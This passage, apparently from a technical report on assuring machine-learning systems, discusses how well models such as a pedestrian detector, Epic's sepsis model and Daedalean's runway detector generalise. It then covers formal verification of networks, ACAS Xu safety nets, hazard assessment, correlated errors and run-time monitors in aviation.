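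Researchers measured a detector's miss rates on 10,000 test images from the Berkeley Deep Drive collection and used them to predict results for subsets of another 70,000, such as images of large groups at night. The share of pedestrians that the detector found varied from 47% to 87% across these subsets. The predictions were off by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for people off the road and 2 to 5 points for people in it, apart from one subset that contained a single image. For people in the road, the predicted detection rates were all too low, which is safer than being too high. The test images included only 484 such people, an average of 16 per context, so many contexts had no data and were counted as failures.

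All those images came from one collection. For two others, JAAD and Cityscapes, the errors rose to about 10 percentage points. The method underestimated detection on JAAD and overestimated it on Cityscapes, which German researchers had recorded with a different camera. If a developer predicted that a system would find 80% of pedestrians and it found 70%, it would miss 50% more pedestrians than expected. Something besides brightness and street type evidently affected detection, and this could not be seen from the prediction.

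### A sepsis model in hospitals

A sepsis model sold by Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, did worse in practice than Epic had reported. The model repeatedly scored hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

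The Michigan team measured the area under the curve (AUC) for Epic's sepsis model, which is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

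A different rate of sepsis in Michigan could not by itself explain the lower AUC, because AUC measures how often a patient with sepsis scores higher than a patient without it, regardless of how many patients are in each group. The timing of the scores mattered more. When the team also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to about 0.80. By then, doctors had often started tests or treatment, and the model could use those records to identify patients they already suspected of having sepsis.

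Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, also with Michigan data. Using scores from the whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and was close to chance with only those from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. A retrospective test that is accurate about the records can therefore still mislead about how useful the model would be in practice, because a warning is worth little once doctors already suspect sepsis.

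Epic disputed the 2021 findings but later changed the model. In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had revised its definition of sepsis onset and was advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures therefore do not describe the revised version. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital does not validate the model at another.

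The FDA had not reviewed the Epic model, but devices it has reviewed often have little public evidence of this kind either. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices. They found a clinical performance study for 505 (56%), while 218 summaries stated that there was none. Only 41 of the 505 studies were prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 12 were randomised trials. Manufacturers may hold unpublished results, so these figures measure how much evidence hospitals can check, not how well the devices work.

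Where outside tests exist, models usually perform worse on them. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 deep-learning algorithms for reading medical scans and found that 70 of them (81%) did worse on data from another source. For 21 (24%), the performance measure, typically the AUC, fell by at least 0.10.

### Flight tests of a runway guidance system

The closest real counterpart to the invented runway detector is a visual landing system built by Daedalean. The company studied it with the FAA, which published the results in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021). Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, who wrote the report, worked for Daedalean.

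A camera takes six 12-megapixel pictures a second. One network finds the runway and passes a small crop of the image to a second network, which estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from these numbers and the runway's width, which is stored in a database, and a filter smooths the result over time. The system was meant for daylight, with the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon, and for distances between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway.

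The team trained and checked the networks with more than 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports, plus 30,000 synthetic ones. They held out random frames, whole approaches and whole runways, so we can compare three degrees of novelty. The figures below show how accurately the second network, at one stage of its training, located the threshold, the near end of the runway.

| Held-out images | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded on 5% of images (pixels) | Errors within the stated uncertainty |
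|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Approaches at Valkaria, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways missing from the training data | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error was about eleven times as large on new runways as on random frames. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network "memorized some aspects" of the training runways. They report that it generalises well to new images of familiar runways, but say that its performance on unfamiliar ones needs more work.

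The last column, which shows how well the network estimates its own uncertainty, may be more worrying. About 68% of the network's errors should fall within one standard deviation, as estimated by the network. On new runways only 27% did, so the network was overconfident where its errors were largest. Software that later uses these estimates to withhold bad guidance would be least reliable on new runways.

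The flight tests took place in Florida on 31 March 2021, in a Cessna 182 with FAA staff on board. The main account covers 18 approaches and two final landings at Melbourne.

| Runway | Approaches in training data | Test approaches | Result in the main account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Good guidance; brief losses during abrupt turns on two approaches |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance began at about 1.4 nautical miles, then closer in as the light faded |
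| Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4 | Good guidance on two approaches, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3 | Good guidance despite strong glare |

On the two failed approaches to runway 12L, the system detected several runways, including a parallel one, and could not identify the correct one. It detected that its estimates were too uncertain and gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. It worked on the daytime landing at Melbourne but did not find the runway on the second landing, which was after dark and well outside its intended conditions. FAA pilots noted that in the evening they could see a runway that the system did not detect.

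An appendix describes more serious failures on two approaches of the second flight. The system locked on to something outside the runway on both approaches and gave wrong guidance on at least one. The appendix places both at Vero Beach 12R, where the main account describes good performance throughout. The two parts number the approaches differently, so it is unclear which runway was involved. A detector for unfamiliar inputs was off during the flights because it was unfinished. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the later version easily recognises the situation and withholds guidance.

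They concluded that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. In a Daedalean press release, which AVweb published as *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), the company's chief executive singled out a runway absent from the system's training data, which the system had detected from almost 5 kilometres away. The release does not mention the approaches without guidance. The flights do show that such a system can work on a runway outside its training data, which the company could not have shown with held-out frames from runways it was trained on.

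These results are weak evidence of how often the model works. Even on the main account, two failures in seven approaches to unseen runways are compatible with a true failure rate from about 4% to 71%, and all seven approaches took place at one airport on one day. Eighteen approaches without a failure would have supported only a claim that the failure rate was below about 15%.

The study also calculates limits on the network's average error, but only to demonstrate the method. The team had not labelled a separate test set, so they used the validation results and assumed that a million test images would give the same values. They left out one runway on which the errors were clearly biased. Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks. At 540 frames per approach, those images would come from roughly 1,850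 approaches. If errors within an approach had a correlation of 0.3, the limits on the average error would be about 13 times as wide as those from the study's formula.

The FAA has continued to sponsor research on camera-based runway systems. In July 2026 it published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a hypothetical three-camera system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. The researchers assume the highest criticality level, A, two levels above what EASA would accept at first. They argue that engineers cannot judge such a network in isolation and must connect its accuracy, robustness and data to specific hazards of the aircraft.

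## Formal verification over the whole input range

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a region, for example that the output never exceeds 1.5 for any input between 0 and 1. Flight tests and held-out data sets check a network only at particular inputs, and developers argue statistically about the rest. If the region covers the whole operational design domain (ODD) and the proof limits the network's error, the developer has shown that the network generalises there, without needing a statistical confidence level. So far this works only for networks with few inputs, on tasks where the correct output is known.

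### How a solver bounds a network's output

A neuron in a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. Engineers call this last step a rectified linear unit (ReLU). A solver can push a whole range of inputs through these steps at once. Take a toy network with one input x, two neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, 2x), h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

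For x between 0 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so the output y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. But y only rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. The calculated range is too wide because it pairs the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which never occur at the same x. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, write that the usefulness of this method, interval arithmetic, is "severely limited by overestimation".

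Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of **abstract interpretation**, in which a solver replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that is guaranteed to contain it. Better solvers also track how each neuron depends on the input. In the toy network, h₁ equals 2x, and h₂ always lies between the straight lines 2x − 1 and x. Subtracting h₂ from h₁ shows that y lies between x and 1, and so between 0 and 1, which is its exact range. The solver DeepPoly uses such lines. They rarely fit this well in a large network, and the overestimation tends to grow from layer to layer.

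Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, describes abstract interpretation as fully automatic, sound by construction and generally not complete. "Sound" means that any property the solver reports as proved is true, and "not complete" means that the solver may fail to prove a true property. For example, interval arithmetic would fail to prove a requirement that y stays below 1.5, but the straight lines would prove it.

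When a solver cannot decide, the developer can split the region into smaller ones or use an exact solver. Exact solvers treat each neuron as two cases, one where its total is positive and one where the ReLU outputs zero. If 300 neurons could be in either case, there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Solvers can rule out most of them early, but the computation required still rises steeply. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computation required by Reluplex, the first solver of its type designed for neural networks, grows exponentially with network size.

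A test cannot replace such a proof, however many points it includes. Suppose a developer tests a network at 1,001 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1 and gets the right output every time. Three extra neurons can add a spike of any height between two neighbouring test points. If the spike were 0.0005 wide, it would affect one input in 2,000 and barely change the held-out error, but a sound solver would include it in the output range. Searching for bad inputs has a similar weakness, because a failed search does not show that none exist. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) contrasts these empirical methods with formal guarantees. It introduces a solver that the French research organisation CEA has been developing since 2019.

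A proof applies to the network as the solver represents it. If that representation uses exact arithmetic but the flight computer rounds every result, the developer must account for the rounding or verify the installed version.

### Proofs that do not need the right answer

EASA and Collins Aerospace ran a joint project, ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), to examine what such proofs could contribute to certification. They published their report in April 2023. Their test case was a network for ground maintenance that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment.

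*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) expresses the requirements on a neural network that estimates equipment life as mathematical properties, including stability and monotonicity. Stability means that a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. Monotonicity could mean, for example, that the estimated life never rises as the measured damage grows. Existing solvers could not efficiently check these properties over all inputs, so the researchers limited the check to a representative set of inputs. Any conclusion about other inputs depends on how representative that set is.

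A network that always output "500 hours" would be useless, even though it would be perfectly stable and its estimate would never rise with damage. Proofs of stability therefore support EASA's objectives on robustness much more than its objectives on generalisation. EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

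Developers can also specify a small part of the correct behaviour and check only that. Cofer describes how engineers used a solver called Marabou to check two such rules on an experimental collision-avoidance network from Boeing. When two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away, as intended. But the solver also found a case in which the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Even a network that satisfied both rules could still give bad advice in the many situations that neither rule covers.

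### Proving that the error is small everywhere

To prove generalisation, the developer has to compare the network's output with the correct output throughout the ODD. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method that Collins Aerospace developed for networks that approximate a function of a few inputs, each with known limits.

The developer divides the input space into cells, which can differ in size. For each cell, an abstract-interpretation solver tries to prove that the network's error stays below a chosen threshold at every point. Where the proof fails, the developer samples or generates new data in that cell, divides the cell further and runs the solver again. The developer uses heuristics to choose the divisions, aiming to need as little new data as possible.

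The solver bounds the network's output inside a cell, but the developer also needs bounds on the correct output between the samples. One way to get them is to use the Lipschitz constant of the true function, the one the network imitates. This constant is the function's maximum rate of change. *Lipschitz Bounds and Curvature-Based Verification* explains how to use a Lipschitz constant for the network itself, as an alternative to working through the layers, but the same idea applies to the true function.

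Suppose the true function is x² for x between 0 and 1, where its slope is at most 2, and the error limit is 0.1. The developer has a sample at x = 0.5, where the right answer is 0.25. The cell around it runs from 0.45 to 0.55, so the right answer anywhere in the cell is within 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 of 0.25, or between 0.15 and 0.35. The solver reports that the network's output lies between 0.22 and 0.29. These ranges allow the network to output 0.29 where the right answer is 0.15, so the proof fails because the error could be 0.14, which is over the limit.

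The developer now cuts the cell into a middle part, which can still use the sample at 0.5, and two outer strips, which need new samples at 0.4625 and 0.5375.

| Cell | Range of the right answer | Range of the network's output | Largest possible error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45–0.55 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.22–0.29 | 0.14 | Not proved |
| 0.475–0.525 | 0.20–0.30 | 0.235–0.27 | 0.07 | Proved |
| 0.45–0.475 | 0.189–0.239 | 0.22–0.25 | 0.06 | Proved |
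| 0.525–0.55 | 0.264–0.314 | 0.25–0.29 | 0.06 | Proved |

The first proof failed because the original cell was too wide for one sample, and the later proofs succeeded on the same network. The developer could also have succeeded without new data by using a tighter slope limit. Between 0.45 and 0.55 the slope of x² is at most 1.1, so the right answer is between 0.195 and 0.305 and the error is at most 0.095. If the proof keeps failing however finely the developer divides a cell, the network probably exceeds the error limit there.

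Once every cell has passed, the error is below 0.1 for every input in the range. The average error is then also below 0.1, however often each input occurs in service. Unlike any statistical test, this verification does not require a representative test set, and its result still holds if the mix of conditions changes, as long as the inputs stay within their limits.

The proof still depends on the slope limit. The slope of x² is easy to calculate, but for a real function the engineers have to justify the limit from physics or from an existing algorithm. If the true function had an unknown steep step, the proof could be wrong inside an apparently safe cell. The method also needs a source of correct answers for the new samples, such as the older algorithm behind Collins's cruising-altitude network.

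Clavière reports that Collins used this method to verify that a neural network for an avionics function generalises. If a project leaves some cells unproved, the regulator needs to know how much of the input space they cover and what the aircraft does when the network's input falls in one.

### Collision avoidance and safety nets

The developer of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has a complete list of right answers. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of nearby aircraft and advise how to avoid them. ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, the version for drones, adds advice to turn. The designers calculated a score for each piece of advice in a very large number of encounters and stored the scores in lookup tables. The system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the highest score.

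The tables are too big for existing aircraft computers. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes of data, and even a table for turns, which has about 180 times fewer entries, takes more than 2 gigabytes. A recent flight-management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Engineers therefore train neural networks to reproduce the tables in much less space.

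The training data here contain every situation in the table and its right answer, so the developers have no reason to hold any back. They encourage overfitting because they want the network to memorise the table. An in-sample test of every entry shows exactly which ones the network gets wrong. The only remaining doubt is about the points between entries, where real aircraft will almost always be.

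A 2021 design called a safety net addressed those points with formal verification. Its developers divided the input space into boxes whose edges were the values listed in the table. For each box, a solver checked whether all the advice the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. Where the solver could not prove this, the developers stored the table's entries for that box. In operation, a checking module searches these stored entries first and runs the network only if it finds none for the current input.

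The verification covered only part of the problem, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and no time left before their closest approach. This part alone contained 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly checked all of them, and two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then worked on the boxes it left undecided. The two best designs agreed with the table about 95% and 96% of the time. Their networks took up 122 and 218 megabytes, but the stored exceptions needed only 162 and 39 kilobytes.

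In 2026, Christensen and colleagues built a different safeguard for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. One, HCAS, advises turns, and the other, VCAS, advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every entry in the tables and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong, rather than proving anything about boxes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
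| Table entries checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop workstation, and the system needs one answer a second. Even a poor network would give the right advice for every table entry, because the store would correct all its mistakes, although the store would have to be larger.

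Christensen and colleagues argue that an exhaustive check of the input range satisfies EASA's Objective LM-04, since the generalisation gap is then zero by construction. They note that EASA's Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into one objective for before training and one for after. The bounds from learning theory remain too loose for the first, but the exhaustive check would meet the second.

The claim of a zero gap holds only at the table entries. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest entry before looking up the answer. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the intruder, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. Rounding could therefore change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees, which shifts the intruder almost 4,000 feet sideways at a range of 50,000 feet. The original tables avoid this rounding by interpolating the scores between neighbouring entries. The 2021 design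 offers a stronger guarantee within its slice, because it covers every point in a box. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave the extension to continuous inputs for later work. Until then, an applicant would need separate evidence that the rounding is safe.

The memory savings are also less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 gigabytes that the ACAS X tables would need, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. A plain list with one byte of advice per entry would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list.

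The approach could save more storage at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a realistic ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the system. A plain list for one part would take 1.2 gigabytes. If a network still got 99.65% of the entries right, its 4.2 million exceptions would fit into less than 100 megabytes. Nobody has yet shown that a small network can reach that accuracy on the full problem.

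Both designs define the table as correct, so if its designers misjudged how quickly pilots respond, the safety net will reproduce their mistake exactly.

### Agreement between networks

Most functions have no table or formula that gives the right answer. For these, researchers have proposed using a solver to compare several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. They assume that correct networks will resemble each other, while faulty ones will each go wrong in a different way. The method uses the differences between networks with equal test scores to pick out the good ones.

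The solver looks for the largest disagreement between two networks f and g anywhere in a chosen region:

d(f, g) = the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all x in the region.

To find the largest difference between two networks' outputs, the developer checks whether the outputs can ever differ by more than a given amount, then raises the amount if they can and lowers it if they can't. Sixteen networks form 120 pairs. After comparing every pair, the developer averages each network's disagreements with the others, discards the quarter of the networks with the highest averages, and repeats the process with the rest.

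In 2023, researchers tried this on 16 networks that balanced a pole on a moving cart. All 16 did well on the short track used in training, but 11 did poorly on a longer, shifted track. The method kept three of the five that did well, without using any results from the longer track. Another experiment used 16 networks that control how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Seven of them could cope with heavy data loss. The method discarded the other nine and ended with the best one.

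These are good results for choosing among candidates, but agreement does not prove that a network is right. If 16 runway detectors had trained only on summer recordings, they might all miss a runway under snow and agree perfectly. Wrong labels in the shared training data could also cause the same error in all of them. Starting the networks from different random points changes how they use the data but does not add information missing from it.

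Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if two networks differ by 0.4 on some input, at least one must be wrong by 0.2 or more, whatever the right answer is. A developer could use such inputs to decide what to record next. The solver makes the search thorough but restricts the method to small networks. Those in the experiments had two hidden layers, with at most 64 neurons in the first and 16 in the second.

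### Why the method does not extend to images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a developer divides each input into ten parts, five inputs give 10^5, or 100,000, cells. At one second per cell, a single processor would check them all in about 28 hours. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs and would give 10^10,000 cells. Refining only the difficult cells helps, but not enough to make checking an image of that size practical. A stricter error limit also requires more cells, even for small systems. With a fixed slope limit, reducing the permitted error to a tenth requires cells about a tenth as wide in every direction, so five inputs need about 100,000 times as many cells.

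The runway detector has no formula for the right answer, and faster computers would not provide one. Somebody would have to say where the runway is in every possible pattern of pixels, most of which do not show a landscape. The right answer also has no useful slope limit, because changing a few pixels can remove a distant runway from the picture.

Developers of image networks therefore usually verify their networks only against small changes to single labelled images, so the tighter bounds of Walker and Lomuscio would help them little. The right answer can be uncertain even after a small change. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues point out in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* that a solver may report a violation that an expert in the field would not accept. For example, if the permitted changes were large enough to blur a faint runway into the surrounding fields, a detector's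 failure to report it would not be an error.

A simulator could avoid the need for the missing formula. It draws each image from a few known values, such as the distance and height of the camera, so the right answer is known for every image it can produce. The developer could then try to prove that the detector is right for every combination of those values instead of for every pattern of pixels. The solver has to analyse the simulator together with the network, which is hard for realistic scenes. *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, a project page from the French computing laboratory LRI, lists networks verified on images of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels. Even a proof for full-sized images would cover only images the simulator can produce.

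## From measured error to a safety claim

Nobody can prove that an image network is right for every possible frame, so the runway developer has to argue from a test result to a claim about landings. Model A was wrong on 0.5% of its training frames and 2.0% of the held-out frames. Suppose half of the held-out errors were missed runways, so the miss rate is 1%. To conclude from these figures that the detector is safe enough for pilots to use, a regulator has to accept eight premises.

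### Eight premises behind the claim

| Premise | Main evidence | One way it fails | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ODD describes real operation | Table of parameters; weather and traffic records | Nobody listed glare from a wet runway | Whether a random sample of ordinary approaches shows anything missing from the table |
| The test data come from the ODD | Share of each condition; coverage of pairs | All test flights took place in summer | Date, airport and weather of each flight |
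| The test set stayed clean | Rules for the split; log of every test run | Frames of one approach are in both sets | The flight that each of a sample of test frames came from |
| The labels are right | Labelling instructions; agreement between annotators | The instructions define the runway wrongly | A sample of labels against surveyed runway corners |
| The metric tracks the hazard | Safety assessment | A low average hides long runs of misses | Errors per approach and the longest run |
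| The confidence level is adequate | Interval based on independent flights | The analyst counts neighbouring frames as independent | The same interval with one result per approach |
| The installed model is the tested one | File hashes; tests on the flight computer | The aircraft prepares images differently | Outputs of both systems for the same raw images |
| Conditions do not drift | Service records | Airports install new lights; the lens ages | How many flights it would take to notice a change |

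The estimated gap of 1.5 percentage points compares results on two sets of frames, so it can stay the same even if most of these premises are false. In 2026, Paul and colleagues studied a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. A network trained on simulated afternoon images had an average squared error of 3.3 on new afternoon images and 68.9 on night images of the same runway. A developer who had recorded only in the afternoon would not have found the larger error.

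The gap between training and test error can also be small when the labels are wrong. Suppose the labelling instructions count the paved area before the landing threshold as part of the runway. Every box in the training and test sets then starts too early. The network learns the mistake and scores well on both. A second team of annotators would agree with the labels if it followed the same instructions, so the reviewer needs an outside reference, such as surveyed coordinates.

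The premise about the installed model covers the preparation of its inputs as well as its weights. In the runway-alignment study, software crops the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each camera image, converts the rest to grey, divides it into 128 boxes and gives the network the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each. If the flight computer cropped the image a few rows lower, the network would get different inputs even though its weights were identical, and comparing file hashes would not reveal the problem. Paul and colleagues therefore require images to be prepared in exactly the same way in development, testing and flight.

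Drift is slow to detect when failures are rare. Suppose the detector fails on one approach in 1,000 and the rate then doubles. Over 10,000 approaches, the operator would expect 20 failures instead of 10. An alarm set at 16 failures would catch the change about 84% of the time, and would go off by chance about 5% of the time if the rate had not changed. Over 1,000 approaches, the operator would expect two failures instead of one, a difference that is practically impossible to distinguish from chance. The operator also needs a way to find out when the detector was wrong, because nobody labels frames in service.

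A leak makes the gap smaller, so a suspiciously small gap is a reason to inspect the split. A small gap is direct evidence that the training score is a fair guide to the score on similar frames. A developer who reports the held-out error does not need to rely on the training score, but still has to defend all eight premises.

### From missed frames to lost guidance

The premise about the metric can be false even if the measured error is accurate. Suppose the detector processes ten frames a second and has a 1% miss rate, with independent misses. Only 0.7% of 500-frame approaches would be free of misses, so the designers can't withdraw the guidance after every miss. Their tracking software carries the last box forward and withdraws guidance only after five misses in a row.

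If misses are independent, the chance that a given frame completes a run of five is 0.01⁵. The expected number of such frames in an hour is

36,000 × 0.01⁵ = 0.0000036,

which is one in about 32 years of continuous use.

Now suppose that a miss is followed by another miss 90% of the time. The overall miss rate can still be 1%, because new runs of misses start less often. The first miss in a run of five has a probability of 0.01 and each of the next four has a probability of 0.9, so the hourly figure is

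36,000 × 0.01 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 236.

This count includes long runs more than once, because each miss after the fifth completes another run of five. The 236 frames belong to about 24 separate losses of guidance an hour, each lasting about a second. On a 50-second approach, the pilot would have about a 28% chance of losing guidance at least once.

Both detectors miss 1% of frames and could have the same generalisation gap. Guidance for large aircraft usually limits failures of "major" severity to about one per 100,000 flight hours. The detector with independent misses would meet that limit, but the other would exceed it by a factor of more than two million.

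A reviewer can tell the two detectors apart without further testing, but only if the developer reports the result for each frame in the original order. In 20,000 frames, each detector would miss about 200. Independent misses would form about 198 separate runs, nearly all one frame long, while persistent misses would form about 20 runs averaging ten frames.

Cima and colleagues explain why either pattern can occur. Some errors are isolated, and changing one pixel may be enough to correct the output, so the next frame is no more likely than usual to be wrong. Other errors occur where the training data were sparse or the task is hard, as with low sun, and the next frame has the same difficulty. Because the guarantees of learning theory limit only the average error over all conditions, Cima and colleagues recommend also checking averages over parts of the operating space.

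How long errors persist can matter more than how often they occur. If the allowance is one loss of guidance in 10,000 approaches, a detector that misses 1% of frames would meet it if a miss led to another no more than about 7% of the time. If a miss led to another 90% of the time, the developer would have to cut the miss rate to about three frames in a million. This calculation is simplified because it assumes the same 90% chance of another miss after every miss. Fog that hides the runway for a whole approach would cause a much longer run of misses.

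### Grading the failures

The severity of a loss of guidance depends on the rest of the aircraft and on the pilot. Engineers determine it in a functional hazard assessment, listing the ways each function can fail and grading the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Cima and colleagues carried out this assessment in *CoDANN II* for Daedalean's detector of other aircraft, first as an aid to a pilot and then as part of an autonomous aircraft. The table gives the main grades, repeating a grade where the assessment has one for both situations.

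| Failure | Pilot aid, no collision threat | Pilot aid, collision threat | Autonomous, no collision threat | Autonomous, collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection stops, with a warning | Minor | Minor | Minor | Hazardous |
| Detection stops, without a warning | Major | Hazardous | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Output is wrong and nobody notices | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

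An unannounced failure to see an aircraft on a collision course is graded hazardous with a pilot on board and catastrophic without one, although the network's error is the same. If there is a pilot, a warning lowers the grade to minor, because the pilot then knows to look outside. Designers therefore value a detector that can flag its own failures. But the runway detector with 24 losses an hour would be unacceptable even with a warning, because the limit for minor failures is normally about one in 1,000 hours.

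The grades depend on assumptions that testing the network cannot support. One is that pilots stay as alert to other traffic as they would be without the system. Pilots have more reason to relax as a detector improves, so a lower error rate could make this assumption less likely to hold. An applicant would need evidence from trials with pilots to support it.

Some of the failures do not involve the network. For example, the system should switch off below 300 feet, and a failure to do so counts as major because traffic on the ground could then trigger false alerts during take-off or landing. The developer can verify this function by ordinary methods.

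The next step would be a fault tree, a diagram from which analysts calculate how often combinations of component failures lead to each graded failure. Daedalean treated its fault trees and the resulting assurance levels as confidential, so the public version of *CoDANN II* leaves them out. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the company turned an error rate per frame into a failure rate per hour, the calculation that a false assumption of independence distorts most.

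### Asking less of the network

Designers can make the safety claim easier to support by having the network do less. Cima and colleagues recommend keeping the learned part as small as possible, as Daedalean did by leaving everything that depends on time to conventional software. They advise against an "end-to-end" design, in which a network turns camera images directly into movements of the rudder and elevators.

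The conventional software usually includes a tracking filter, which combines each detection with a prediction from earlier ones. If the detector's position errors are typically 6 metres and independent, averaging ten frames reduces them to about 1.9 metres. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces them only to about 5.7 metres. Averaging does not reduce a constant error, such as a runway position that is always 6 metres too far left. Standard filters are designed for errors that average zero and are uncorrelated over time, so the developer has to test both conditions on the network's output.

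Carrying the last box forward for longer has the same weakness. If misses were independent, waiting for 20 of them instead of five would make losses practically impossible, but with the 90% repeat rate, losses would fall only from about 24 an hour to about five. An aircraft at 100 knots would also cover about 100 metres on extrapolated positions before the pilot lost guidance.

Extra sensors help if they fail for different reasons. If three sensors are each wrong on 1% of frames, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on one frame in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause that makes all three wrong at once, such as darkness, they are wrong together on at least one frame in 1,000.

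The runway-alignment system that Paul and colleagues describe has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each with its own network. The flight-management system announces a failure if all three outputs disagree for ten cycles in a row. The network they consider had a test error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the three daytime conditions. Three copies could easily make similar mistakes in the dark, and if their outputs agreed, the system would not announce a failure. The training and test images also came from a simulated camera on the right wing, so they provide no direct evidence of how the network would perform at the other two positions. Paul and colleagues offer the redundancy as a simple illustration, and a real applicant would have to measure how often the units fail together.

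Giving the pilot independent guidance can also bring the detector within EASA's criticality limits. This weakens the claim that the evidence about the network has to support, without improving the evidence itself.

### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks in flight whether the network's inputs or outputs lie within what the developers tested. A US standard for drones, ASTM F3269-17, defines an architecture based on this idea. A complex function controls the vehicle, a simpler, fully assured monitor checks it, and a switch transfers control to a fully assured recovery function if the monitor detects danger. According to Cima and colleagues, EASA does not recognise the standard as a means of compliance.

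In 2020, Cofer and colleagues built an aircraft taxiing system that pairs a neural network with a monitor. The network finds the centre line, and the monitor can stop the aircraft for any of three reasons: its position from satellite and inertial navigation is outside the safety margins, a conventional vision algorithm gives a very different result from the network, or the camera image looks unfamiliar. The designers did not rely on the last check for safety.

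Such a check is called an out-of-distribution detector. Simple versions measure the brightness, contrast and texture of a frame and compare them with the ranges in the development data. A more elaborate version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. A poor reconstruction suggests the image is unlike those the autoencoder was trained on.

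These detectors can show that a frame is unusual, but a frame that passes may still be unfamiliar. A detector reduces the 786,432 numbers in a tile of 512 by 512 colour pixels to a few, so a runway under snow could have the same brightness and contrast as pale concrete in sunshine. Correcting the image can also hide a problem, because software that brightens a dark frame restores its average brightness but not the lost detail. Cima and colleagues want developers to quantify the probability that unfamiliar data go undetected, which is difficult when nobody thought to include the most dangerous cases.

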